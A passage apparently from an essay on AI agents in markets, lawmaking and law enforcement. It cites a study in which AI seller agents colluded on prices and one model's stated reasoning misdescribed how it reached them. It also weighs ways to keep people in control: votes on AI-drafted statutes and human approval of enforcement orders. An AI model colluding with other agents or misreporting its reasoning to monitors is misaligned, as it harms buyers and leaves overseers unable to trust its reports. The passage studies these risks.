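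Developers could let agents communicate and then check the agents' reasoning for signs of collusion, but this is unreliable too. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model's reasoning openly stated a goal of cooperating but misdescribed how the model reached its prices. The model that described its reasoning most faithfully still charged more than the competitive price.

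The most direct answer to Kolt's concern about lawmaking is to give people the final say. A legislature could let AI agents draft statutes but require its elected members to vote on them. By Mailath and colleagues' argument, however, this requirement would have no effect unless the enforcers refused to apply rules that people had not approved, so AI enforcers would have to be built to refuse. Kolt suggests that governments could require documents such as Claude's constitution to steer models more explicitly towards obeying the law, and notes that legal compliance is not among that document's "hard constraints". He recognises that this approach becomes circular if AI agents also write the law.

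People would have more influence if enforcement also depended on them. For example, the law could require a human official to approve any order to freeze a bank account or detain someone. This would slow enforcement, and it would achieve little if officials approved thousands of orders a day without reading them. The requirement would also have to be hard to remove. If a government could switch to automatic enforcement whenever its officials refused, it would no longer need their support, and their refusal would have no more effect than the human buyer's boycott.
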